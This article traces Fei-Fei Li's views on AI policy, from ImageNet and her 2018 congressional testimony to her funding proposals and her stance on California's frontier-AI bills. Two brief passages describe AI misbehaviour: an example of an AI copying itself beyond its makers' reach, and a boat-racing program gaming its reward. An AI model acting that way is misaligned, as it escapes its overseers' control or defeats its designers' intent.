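# Fei-Fei Li's views on AI risk and regulation before the SB 1047 debate

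## Fei-Fei Li and the idea of human-centered AI

Fei-Fei Li (born 1976) is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that teaches machines to recognize what is in a picture. She is best known for ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs that helped start the current era of AI. From 2018 she was also a leading public voice on AI policy. She testified at a House hearing that year, helped launch the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) in 2019, and published a memoir in 2023. In August 2024 she publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models.

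### ImageNet and the years to 2018

Li grew up in China and earned a physics degree at Princeton in 1999, then a doctorate in electrical engineering. ImageNet began as a bet that a lack of data was holding computer vision back. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a set of slides on the project's history, describes it as a shift of attention from modeling to data, and "lots of data." *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the founding paper from Li's group at Princeton, describes a plan to collect 500 to 1,000 photographs for each of most of the 80,000 synonym groups in WordNet, a database of English words.

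Photographs were easy to find on the internet but hard to check. The team first thought of using undergraduates, but calculated that checking 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 categories, three times per image and at two images a second, would take about 19 years of uninterrupted work. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, made the project feasible, and some 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted the images between 2007 and 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

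A contest made the dataset famous. From 2010, research teams trained their programs on the same 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images, and the organizers scored them on photographs whose labels they had held back. The usual score was the "top-5 error," the share of photographs for which the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning figure as 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a neural network, a program that learns its own rules from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Neural networks had been out of fashion, and Li and Deng list their return among the project's "unexpected outcomes." AlexNet's win persuaded much of the field that this old method would work with enough data and fast enough chips. By 2015 the winning program's error was 3.57%, below the roughly 5%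 error of a trained human.

ImageNet was a university project, free to anyone, which may help explain why Li later argued so hard that academics need their own data and computing power. She directed Stanford's AI Lab from 2013 to 2018. In 2017, according to the IT History Society's *Fei-Fei Li*, she co-founded AI4ALL, a nonprofit that brings students from underrepresented groups into AI programs at universities and companies. She spent a sabbatical at Google from January 2017 to September 2018, according to Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li*, as a vice president and as chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other organizations. She was a Google executive when she wrote the essay that introduced human-centered AI to a wide public.

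### Why her views before SB 1047 matter

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, imposed duties on developers of the largest AI models. The version both houses had passed by August 29, 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms," such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage.

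On August 6, three weeks before the final votes, Li (2024) argued in the Fortune article *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee. She thought its "kill switch" would scare programmers away from open-source models, which anyone may download and alter, and would cripple the university research that depends on them. She also objected that the bill set an arbitrary threshold and did nothing about bias or deepfakes. "I am not anti-AI governance," she added. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms and did not require anyone to predict every use. The final text limits the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controls, which weakens her kill-switch objection. However, she was criticizing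 a slightly earlier version, since LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows amendments on August 19 and 22.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The same day, he named Li and two other experts, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state design guardrails (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out on June 17, 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but favored public disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, testing by outsiders and a system for reporting harms after release.

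Three months later, on September 29, 2025, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which cites the group's work. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It keeps the figure of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Li and her two co-leads welcomed the law in a statement included in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), describing it as a move toward the "trust but verify" principles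 of their report.

Li opposed SB 1047 and, less than fourteen months later, welcomed SB 53, another bill on frontier developers with the same computing threshold. She may have changed her mind, or SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audit, may have been closer to what she had wanted all along. Her record before August 2024 is the best evidence for deciding between these explanations.

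### The terms of the argument

Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. One example would be an AI system that copied itself beyond its makers' reach, gathered resources and could never be switched off. SB 53's threshold for a "catastrophic risk" is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

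People often discuss existential risk together with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. A program that could draft a contract, diagnose a patient and plan a bridge as well as the relevant professionals would be a candidate, unlike AlexNet, which could only name objects in photographs. A stricter definition, which Bommasani and colleagues borrow from the International AI Safety Report, requires human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks."

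The harms that Li called urgent were present ones, such as bias, disinformation, loss of privacy and job disruption. In March 2018, at a panel with Li that VentureBeat covered, the former White House technology chief Megan Smith cited MIT researchers' recent finding that commercial facial recognition systems failed on people of color. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues sorted AI risks by strength of evidence. Following the International AI Safety Report, they counted bias and privacy violations as established harms, but they listed large-scale effects on jobs with biological attacks and loss of control, as risks for which the evidence was "unclear but growing." The label "present" can therefore mislead a little, because on that sorting the evidence for job disruption was no firmer than the evidence for some of the dangers that worried Li's critics.

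Another question is whom a rule should bind. Upstream regulation applies to those who develop a model, and SB 1047's requirement of a safety protocol before training is a clear example. Downstream regulation applies to those who use a model in a field such as medicine or lending. California adopted a downstream rule, SB 1120, in the same month as the veto. Under SB 1120, if health insurers use an AI tool to help review treatment, the tool must consider the individual patient's clinical history and may not replace a health care provider's decision.

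### The essay of March 2018

Li was using the phrase "human-centered AI" by December 2017, when she told the political scientist Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *Ok, Google* (2017), that automation should mean augmenting people's abilities. She first set out the idea in full on March 7, 2018, in a New York Times essay that Google, her employer, also published on its blog as *How to make AI that’s good for people*. She worried that enthusiasm for AI was keeping people from "reckoning with its looming effects on society." She argued that human concerns should guide AI because humans make it, intend it to behave like humans, and are affected by it. She drew three goals from this argument.

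One of the ideas in Li's human-centered AI is that AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence. Her lab had a program that wrote captions for photographs, and it described one picture as "a man riding a horse," though both were bronze sculptures. It also correctly described zebras grazing beneath a rainbow, but its caption didn't reflect the beauty of the scene. Li argues that machines with so little grasp of context cannot anticipate what people need. She proposes that programmers work with cognitive scientists, psychologists and sociologists, and she presents this as a return to AI's origins. Deep learning drew on research on the visual cortex of cats, and ImageNet drew on WordNet, the work of the cognitive scientist George Miller. Her proposal is more a research program than a policy, but it shows how she saw the technology in 2018, when her examples were of machines that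 cause trouble because they understand too little.

Her second goal is for AI to enhance people, not replace them. In surgery, she suggests, software and specialized hardware could keep track of mundane tasks and guard against error, fatigue and distraction, freeing surgeons to use their dexterity and ability to adapt. In senior care, sensors could monitor drug dosages and go through safety checklists so that human carers can give more attention to the people they look after. In both examples, machines take over the repetitive, error-prone or dangerous parts of a job, while people keep the creative, intellectual and emotional parts, for which Li considers them "still best suited."

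Li introduces the third goal by conceding that no amount of ingenuity will fully remove the threat of job displacement. She writes that concern for the effect on humans should therefore guide the development of AI at each step. She also briefly lists other dangers, without arguing for any of them: bias against underrepresented communities, the conflict between AI's need for data and people's right to privacy, and the geopolitical consequences of a global race for machine intelligence.

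Her proposals in response are modest. Universities should connect computer science with the social sciences and the humanities through joint projects and courses. Governments should do more to encourage computer science education, especially among girls and racial minorities. Companies should adopt ethical AI policies "that temper ambition with responsibility."

Li proposes nothing that would bind developers, such as a license, compulsory test, disclosure duty or liability rule, and the word "regulation" does not appear in the essay. She describes government as an educator. She does not discuss loss of control, though she comes closest in the closing line, which says that however autonomous technology becomes, its impact "will always be our responsibility." That makes people responsible if something goes wrong, but it does not address whether they could lose the ability to correct a sufficiently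 autonomous system.

Silence in a newspaper essay of under a thousand words is weak evidence of what its author believes. Li's answer to a question from Bremmer three months earlier is better evidence. He had asked about warnings that AI could mean the end of humanity. She compared the algorithms of the day with her 22-month-old child, who could see, move, speak and communicate emotion, and judged that the field was "very, very, very far" from a machine with such abilities. She also said that any technology could become a Pandora's box, and that people should be on guard and engage government policymakers. She set the danger aside because it was distant, but did not call it impossible, so her view ought to change if the danger gets closer.

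### Would employers want it?

Picciano (2018) raised an economic objection to the essay in *Fei-Fei Li*, a blog post published the same day. He granted that Li's recommendations would be fine if everybody in the world supported them, but then quoted Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University: "If technology can replace human beings on the job, it will." Aoun argued that stopping business owners from buying labor-saving machines would mean changing the basic incentives of a market economy. If he is right, the designer's intentions matter rather little. For example, a hospital that buys a tool built to assist its nurses can use the time saved to give each patient more attention or to employ fewer nurses.

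Li had heard a version of this objection before she wrote, when Bremmer told her that fiduciary duty and short-term profit were driving AI companies and wondered what values would result. She agreed that technology reflects collective values and that such problems would affect it deeply, then spoke of colleagues at Stanford and Google who were working on health care, education and fairness. Her answer was about people's motives, so it did not address the objection that good motives lose out to competition.

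The essay does a bit better because Li avoids the naive version of her position by admitting that some displacement will happen whatever designers do. The division of labor in her second goal also implies that when a machine cannot do the whole job, an employer gains more by pairing it with a person than by dismissing the person. Researchers can strengthen that effect by choosing to build assistive tools. But this economic argument holds only as long as machines remain poor at the creative, intellectual and emotional parts of work, and her first goal is to give them the kind of understanding those parts require. One laboratory's choice also cannot stop another from building the replacement. A tax on automation or a minimum staffing rule in hospitals would change employers' incentives, but Li proposes neither.

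## The 2018 House testimony

Li gave her first congressional testimony on June 26, 2018, less than four months after the essay. Her memoir, which Macmillan has excerpted online, opens with her on the way to the hearing. Two subcommittees of the House Science Committee had called it to learn how narrow AI, which does one kind of task, differs from AGI, and what AGI could mean for society. Li had not discussed AGI in her essay.

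Li submitted a written statement, spoke and took questions at the hearing, and later answered further questions in writing. The official record is the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). She appeared as chair and co-founder of AI4ALL. AI4ALL's same-day notice, *Fei-Fei Li speaks about AI on Capitol Hill*, does not mention that she also worked for Google, but Representative Barbara Comstock, who opened the hearing, did when she introduced Li.

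### Project Maven

The Google job had drawn Li into a public dispute that spring over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google joined the program in September 2017, and the press revealed its role in March 2018, the month of Li's essay. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and at least a dozen resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the deal was worth only $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a member of the defense sales team who put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the program's budget to reach $250 million a year.

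Li took part in that email discussion about whether and how to announce the contract. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote to a head of defense sales, according to Business Insider, which quoted the New York Times. She explained that weaponized AI was probably one of the most sensitive topics in the field and that the story would be "red meat to the media." In lines published by The Intercept, she added that Google Cloud had spent 2017 building a theme of "Democratizing AI," that she and Greene had been discussing "Humanistic AI for enterprise," and that she would be "super careful to protect these very positive images." When the emails came out, she told the Times that it was "deeply against my principles to work on any project" that she thought would weaponize AI.

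In the published lines, she worries about how the contract would look but neither defends it nor objects to it, so they don't establish what she thought of it. Her public reply is consistent with the emails if she accepted Greene's assurance that Maven was "not for lethal purposes." But The Intercept (2018) described the aim as helping analysts interpret drone footage so that the military could better target its strikes on the Islamic State. The emails also show that an idea close to human-centered AI was already part of Google Cloud's sales message in September 2017. She built a Stanford institute around the idea after leaving the company, which suggests she was sincere, but its use in marketing is a reason to give more weight to what she proposed than to the slogan.

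Greene told staff on June 1 that Google would let the Maven contract lapse in March 2019. On June 7 the company published AI principles. No member of either subcommittee asked Li about Maven.

### What she asked for in writing

Li's written statement, *House Science Committee Testimony*, restates the three goals of human-centered AI and goes further on policy than the essay does. She wants policymakers to discuss AI as actively as nuclear technology, biotech and energy security. She argues that this requires all three branches of government to have a much better working knowledge of AI and regular contact with industry and universities. She calls the technology "simply too important to be owned by private interests alone" and proposes publicly funded research as a transparent and ethical foundation for it. She also asks for money for science and engineering education, with an emphasis on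 AI and on reaching underrepresented students.

Her most concrete idea about regulation is a single sentence, in which she writes that licensing and certification "will have to expand" to include technology that can do medical, legal and other highly regulated work without human involvement. For example, a state that licenses doctors would require something comparable of a program that diagnosed patients on its own. Such a rule falls near the downstream end of AI regulation because it depends on how the technology is used. It would not cover a model that nobody had put to regulated work, however powerful.

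Li argued that an AI system's ability to explain its reasoning would be critical in parole hearings and loan applications. She then said she expected ethics, and "the laws that codify them," to evolve to settle who is responsible for the results as AI systems take on more consequential roles.

She presents both points as forecasts and does not name an agency or a standard, or say who should be liable. They still go further than the March essay, which proposed nothing binding. Her strongest proposal, licensing, was in the written version but not in her spoken statement, where she told the members only that it was time to prepare for AI's effect "on laws, ethics, and even culture."

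She was blunter about jobs than in March. She cited a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could in theory automate half of all work activities, and called it alarming. At the hearing she asked members to think about tasks instead of whole jobs. She had spent days with her mother in an intensive care unit, where a nurse does hundreds of different tasks in a shift, and she suggested that AI could take over some of them, such as typing up patient charts. This is a better argument than the essay's, but nursing is a favorable case. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had just named call-center and retail workers as the ones at risk. Li's argument is much less reassuring for people whose whole job consists of a few tasks that a machine can do.

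### Company ethics policies

Li asked businesses to better balance their shareholders' interests with their obligations to users and society. She was happy that some companies had published guidelines setting ethical boundaries, though she called this "just a start." She named no company, but Google had published its AI principles 19 days before she testified. They ruled out surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that it was unclear which norms and weapons Google meant.

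Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). In 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest, but management did not give way. In May 2018, a columnist for Fortune (2018) had concluded from the Maven affair that "we probably can't rely on tech companies to police themselves." On the evidence of Google's pledge, he was right. Li had not claimed that guidelines were enough, but she proposed nothing that would hold a company to its own guidelines once they conflicted with its business interests.

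### Who would write ethics into law

Representative Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon had read the line about laws that codify ethics and asked Li how this would happen and who would decide what is ethical. Li replied that it was "critical that we have ethical guidelines" and that government, universities and industry would all have to join a dialogue. Bonamici asked whether anyone was organizing one. Li pointed to the principles that Silicon Valley companies were starting to publish and to university seminars and classes. She said she hoped government would take part and invest in such efforts.

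Bonamici had asked about law, but Li talked about guidelines and dialogue and named no statute or regulator. Her written statement contained a better answer, because licensing authorities already decide who may practice medicine or law, and she could have proposed extending their powers to software. She may just not have thought of it, with Bonamici's five minutes running out.

A little later, Representative Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut compared AI with gene editing and asked whether AI needed centers that bring in ethicists. Li agreed that nuclear physics and biology had shown the importance of ethics. She doubted that there was "a single recipe" and suggested centers, institutions, boards and government committees to open the dialogue. Her two precedents also support binding regulation, since the federal government licenses nuclear reactors and must approve new drugs before companies can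 sell them.

The other witnesses were no more eager for binding rules on developers. Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, said he saw no need for a new agency. Persons recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products while regulators watch for problems. Li went slightly further in her written answers, which the House Science Committee printed with the transcript. She wrote that governments could use "funding, public research projects and even legislation" to keep AI research transparent and committed to the common good. The word "even" suggests that she saw legislation as the strongest of these measures, and she did not describe what it should contain.

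### "My doomsday scenario"

Comstock had opened the hearing by quoting Elon Musk, who called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization. She thought losing control of machines was farfetched but worth discussing. Representative Marc Veasey of Texas then asked the whole panel whether the worst-case scenario was a legitimate concern and, if so, what could be done.

Brockman compared thinking about AGI in 2018 to thinking about the internet in the late 1950s, and asked the members to imagine 60 years of surprises arriving much faster. He described malicious users, unsafely built technology, and bad choices about who owns the technology and what values it has as "real risks". Persons advised against letting science fiction drive the discussion and preferred to look at risks in context, because those of automated vehicles differ from those of financial services. Li did not answer,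 but this is little evidence of her views, since Veasey had put the question to "anybody on the panel" and then used his remaining time on a follow-up for Brockman.

She came back to the subject herself when Esty asked about diversity. Someone had just used the term doomsday scenario, Li recalled. If people woke up 20 years from now and saw a lack of diversity among the field's leaders and practitioners, "that would be my doomsday scenario." She gave three reasons:

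- AI could create jobs and improve the quality of life, and people of all backgrounds should take part in that.
- A broader pool of talent would make the field more innovative and creative.
- Justice requires it, because a field that does not represent humanity could produce face recognition that works best on white men, or algorithms that make unfair loan decisions.

These are good reasons to want a more diverse field, but they do not bear on Veasey's question, because they do not change how likely it is that people could lose control of an advanced system. Li did not claim that they did, and it would be unfair to read her remark as a denial of existential risk, since she was answering a question about diversity and borrowed a vivid phrase. The remark is better evidence of her priorities, because she chose to talk about who builds the technology even after the worst case had been raised.

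Even on bias, one of the witnesses disagreed with Li about the cause. She had told the subcommittees that a lack of diversity among developers would be among the primary causes of biased algorithms. Jaime Carbonell, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, wrote afterwards that underrepresentation was "not the central problem" in biased data. He argued that the data matters most, whoever handles it. A system that learns only from crime reports might conclude that most activities are criminal, regardless of who is on the team. He granted that researchers' backgrounds influence which problems they choose to study, and that a more balanced field would largely correct this. His account seems more precise, and it weakens Li's third reason without refuting it. A diverse team may be more likely to notice that a face recognition system fails on darker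 skin, but it still has to test for that failure.

### Li and Brockman

Brockman based his case for taking AGI seriously on computing power. OpenAI had found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Growth of that size takes a little over five years at this pace, and Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, would have produced about a 12-fold increase in the same time. He expected the rapid growth to continue for five more years on proven hardware. He told the members that nobody knew whether this would be enough to produce AGI, so "we can't confidently rule it out."

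Persons thought AGI was unlikely for decades, if it came at all. Li gave no date, but she called AI a nascent science with "a long, long way to go" and compared its state to physics before Newton. That comparison supports modesty about what AI could do in 2018, but it is weak evidence that AGI was far off, because a field without a settled theory has trouble predicting its next advance. Brockman made roughly this point.

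Li and Brockman differed more sharply over how AI might go wrong. Li quoted the technology ethicist Shannon Vallor, who said that there are no independent machine values and that "machine values are human values." On this view, people who want better machines should look to the people who make them. Brockman warned of a danger this view leaves out, that of machines "pursuing goals that are mis-specified by their operator." In his written answers, he gave the example of a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded the program for its score and expected it to learn to finish the race quickly. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, while crashing into other boats and catching fire.

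Nobody at OpenAI wanted that. The designers' values were fine, but the score they chose represented those values poorly. A more diverse team with excellent intentions could make the same mistake. Vallor's line is true in the sense that people choose the objective, and Li was right that they remain responsible for the outcome. But making a machine pursue what its designers mean is a technical problem, and Li's testimony does not address it.

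Li and Brockman both stressed how little anyone knew, but they drew different lessons from it. Brockman wanted government to start measuring progress through public competitions and standard test environments, so that policymakers could rely on forecasts instead of intuition. He suggested that this work would also give government teams a reason to talk to their counterparts abroad. Li, whose ImageNet contest was the best-known measure of this kind, supported research to assess AI's effect on jobs but did not ask for any tracking of what AI systems could do.

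Li called for humility in her written answers. She was certain that people would make mistakes with AI, and she wanted them to learn from these mistakes, "contain them before they grow," and develop practices that anticipate human imperfections. That is sensible advice for biased loan software, which a lender can correct or withdraw, but it does not work for mistakes that cannot be undone, including any that cause an existential catastrophe. Brockman wrote that "we don't have the luxury of waiting" to see how AGI affects society before dealing with its challenges. His policy was safer if AGI was a real possibility within a few decades, and measurement would have taken few resources if it was not.

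### The caution against "AGI"

Comstock sent the witnesses a follow-up question about the best research path toward AGI and who should pursue it. Li recommended that AI researchers work with neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, then added, "I caution against the notion of 'AGI' as the focus of this endeavor." The question was about how to build AGI, not about its dangers, so she was objecting to AGI as a research goal. Her reasons still bear on how much attention the subject deserves.

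Her first reason was that researchers did not agree on whether a distinction between AGI and AI was necessary, "or even whether it makes sense." The definitions given at the hearing supported her point. Comstock defined AGI as intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks, Persons as intelligence on par with or beyond that of humans, and Brockman as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman conceded that the field had not entirely agreed on a definition. It still has not, and the 2025 California report that Li co-led used yet another one.

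Li was right that there was no consensus on what AGI meant, but that was a poor reason to put the subject aside, because an imprecise term can still refer to something important. Brockman described generality as a spectrum and expected systems to move along it, and they have. By 2026, single commercial models could converse, translate, write software and interpret images. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that the Pentagon deal carried "huge risks" because Google offers general-purpose models that it has not trained or evaluated for military work. Such models are also hard to fit into Li's licensing proposal, which works best when a company builds a product for one regulated task. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 used a threshold of computing operations, which did not require agreement on a definition of AGI.

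Her second reason, which she considered more important, was that AI was already playing a pivotal role in the world, including in finance, criminal justice and health care. She expected its influence to grow. She was right about AI's role in 2018, and her prediction has held up well. AI's influence is a strong reason to work on present harms but a weaker reason to neglect later ones, because the size of one problem does not determine how much effort another deserves. Brockman agreed that bias, privacy and fairness required serious attention, but argued that companies already had the most incentive to fix these problems, while AGI was neglected and might arrive sooner than people thought.

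His claim about incentives was probably too generous to companies, as Google's later retreat from its pledge suggests. His argument about timing is stronger than Li's. Li treated the AI that affects people now and the AI that might one day be general as separate subjects competing for attention. Now that general-purpose models are in daily use, the two overlap, and a policy for present harms has to deal with general systems too.

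### Universities and computing power

Representative Paul Tonko of New York asked what universities needed to excel in AI. Li asked for investment in basic research, which she thought industry's spending could not replace while so many questions remained open. She also wanted students of law and policy to take courses in AI. Brockman agreed and added that companies paid AI researchers far more than universities could, and that the research now required enormous computing resources. OpenAI's latest system, which played the strategy game Dota 2, had needed about 10,000 machines, and he did not see how academics would get access to that many. Li soon made academic access to computing the center of her own policy work.

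## Public investment and government purchasing, 2019 to September 2023

Li's sabbatical at Google ended in September 2018. On March 18, 2019, she and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost, launched Stanford HAI as its co-directors. Over the next four and a half years, she turned human-centered AI into a policy program with a stated cost, most of it for public research.

### The launch of Stanford HAI

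The institute began with a conversation in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016, according to Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), which the two directors wrote for the launch. Li told Etchemendy, who was buying the house next door, that the people building new technology nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering. She wanted the humanities and social sciences to influence them. The founding group therefore included an economist, a bioengineer and a political scientist as well as computer scientists. The institute's three principles were the goals of Li's 2018 essay, reordered so that the initials of their key words (human, augment, intelligence) spelled HAI.

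By the launch, Stanford faculty had started about 50 projects with the institute's money. The directors listed eleven examples, including work on biased algorithms, intensive care, self-driving cars and the legal implications of AI. None was about people losing control of an advanced system, though one aimed to make machine learning more robust and interpretable, which could also help with that problem.

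Li and Etchemendy wrote that some technology companies had violated the trust and privacy of their customers and that others had released products that "were not properly safety tested." They offered policy summits, courses for executives and journalists, and a summer "Congressional Bootcamp" rather than the obvious remedy for untested products, a rule that requires testing.

### The conversation with Harari

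On April 22, 2019, Li appeared at Stanford with Yuval Noah Harari, a historian who also writes about humanity's future. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of Wired, published the transcript as *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?* It contains Li's fullest discussion of long-term danger from these years.

Harari expressed his fear as a formula, B × C × D = HH, in which biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data gives the ability to "hack humans." By this he meant predicting people's choices better than they can, and so being able to manipulate them. He said people could gradually leave decisions about jobs, partners and votes to algorithms, or a dictatorship could track everyone all day with biometric sensors.

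Li answered that AI was "very, very, very far" from such power, the words she had used with Bremmer in 2017, and that she did not know how many decades away it was. She also objected that Harari pictured a powerful AI, or a small group that owned one, with no society around it. She said people had lived with dangerous technologies before, and if they had left one to a bad actor "without any regulation, multinational collaboration, rules, laws, moral codes," it might have destroyed people or hurt them on a massive scale.

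Harari answered her first point well. He said an algorithm does not have to know people perfectly, only better than they know themselves, and most people do not know themselves very well. If he is right, the distance to AGI offers little protection. Li's second point is stronger. But if laws are part of the reason earlier technologies did not end in disaster, AI needs laws too, and Li did not name any that evening.

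An audience member asked Li about the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its explainability. Li doubted that there had to be one, but if there was, she thought it resembled the seat belt, which takes drivers a little time and which society accepts for the sake of safety. Governments require carmakers to install seat belts, so her comparison fits a duty on developers at least as well as a duty on users. Li herself called the trade-off only "a societal decision we have to make."

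Li and Harari also disagreed about who would be able to build AI. Li pointed out that a Stanford research paper reached the whole world almost immediately through open repositories. Harari asked what somebody in Yemen or Nicaragua was supposed to do with the paper without the data or the infrastructure. Li still thought that academia "continues to play a huge role" in AI research, and Stanford HAI's *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019) reports her view that universities were better suited than companies to serving ordinary citizens. Within six months, she was making an argument similar to Harari's on behalf of American universities.

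### $120 billion over ten years

Li and Etchemendy published their program on October 22, 2019, as Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* (2019). They called the country's lack of preparation "a national emergency in the making" and asked the federal government to invest at least $120 billion over ten years. VentureBeat gives the breakdown in annual sums:

- $7 billion for interdisciplinary public research, including regional research hubs and a "National Research Cloud" that would supply data and high-performance computing for work in the public interest.
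- $3 billion for education, with an emphasis on inclusion. Li and Etchemendy described this as double what the federal government was spending on science and technology teaching in schools.
- $2 billion for entrepreneurs, as grants, investment and technical help.

For comparison, the Trump administration had committed nearly $1 billion to AI research for 2020. The proposed money was all for building up AI. A fourth proposal, which had no budget, was the only one that might have restrained anyone. It was for "clear, actionable international standards and guidelines for the ethical use of AI," building on principles such as the OECD's.

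They wrote that there was "plenty to be concerned about," but that "the Terminator isn't one of them." If the country failed to share the gains fairly, they expected "greater concentrations of wealth and power for the elite few" and powerlessness for most of the world.

Li said more about the Terminator in *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*, a New America interview with Anne-Marie Slaughter, who heads the think tank. She recalled that around 2014 prominent people were stoking fears of killer machines, while she was the only woman on the faculty of Stanford's AI lab. Anyone truly worried about Terminators, she argued, should think about who creates AI, because its creators strongly influence its values. This goes further than her 2018 "doomsday scenario" remark, since she now claimed that diversity affects the danger itself. But the boat-racing program that Brockman described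 to Congress is still a counterexample, because its designers' values were not at fault.

### The National AI Research Resource

The research cloud outlasted the rest of the program. Li and Etchemendy argued for it in a piece that Stanford HAI dates to March 28, 2020. They called it the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public facility that would give academic and nonprofit researchers computing power and data. Congress and the White House commissioned a task force on the idea, and Li served on it, according to the Computer History Museum.

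In July 2023, senators and representatives from both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would have established the NAIRR in law under the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. Congress did not pass it. The NSF instead launched a pilot under an executive order that President Biden signed later in 2023, according to MeriTalk. Axios (2024) reported that the pilot opened in January 2024 and was supposed to last two years.

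The NAIRR pilot has continued past its planned term. In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations center to turn it into permanent infrastructure. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that the award is $35 million over five years and that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Congress still has not passed a law establishing the NAIRR. Senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in April 2026, and the House Science Committee approved the House version by 29 votes to 0 in June, but LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action by early September.

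Li won support for creating the NAIRR, but not at the scale she wanted. The new award is $7 million a year, a thousandth of the $7 billion she and Etchemendy wanted for public research. The comparison is a little unfair because the award pays for coordination and support, not computers. But the House bill would fund the resource through donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* also warns that demand and hardware costs are outpacing public investment in research computing generally.

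### "Wild claims" from two sides

In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, Li and the political scientist Rob Reich met President Biden with other AI experts. They told him that this was America's "moonshot moment" and that the government should invest in AI as it had in NASA. In their account, published by Stanford HAI (2023), they call deepfakes a near-term threat and say that "careful regulation is crucial." They then warn that stifling innovation could let another power take the lead and deprive people of life-saving discoveries.

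Li took the same message to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on September 14. Her written testimony, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (Li, 2023), began with the "wild claims" that senators were hearing from two sides. Some people, driven by industry hype, promised AI would fix everything. Others said it would "lead to the end of the world through a biological or nuclear catastrophe." Li said she too loved "a good science fiction story," and that one of her goals was to demystify such claims.

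The rest of her testimony does not return to the catastrophe. It describes uses of AI in medicine and government, several present harms, and what Washington should do, but it gives no reason to think that AI could not help someone make a biological weapon. In 2017 and 2019 she had set the worst case aside on the grounds that the technology was far too weak. Now she told the senators that language models such as GPT-4 had brought the field to "an inflection point," so she needed to re-examine that reason, but she did not. Her argument against the promise that AI would fix everything was stronger, because the harms she described count against it.

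Someone could also reject both claims as she worded them and still worry. A biological attack could kill a great many people without ending the world, and the California report Li co-led in 2025 listed such attacks among the risks for which evidence was growing. She discussed existential risk at more length in interviews over the following months.

### Surveillance, credit and health data

Li did describe specific harms. For example, technology that could save lives by preventing hospital infections might one day serve "as an active form of surveillance against people." Li had herself worked for years on sensors and cameras in health care.

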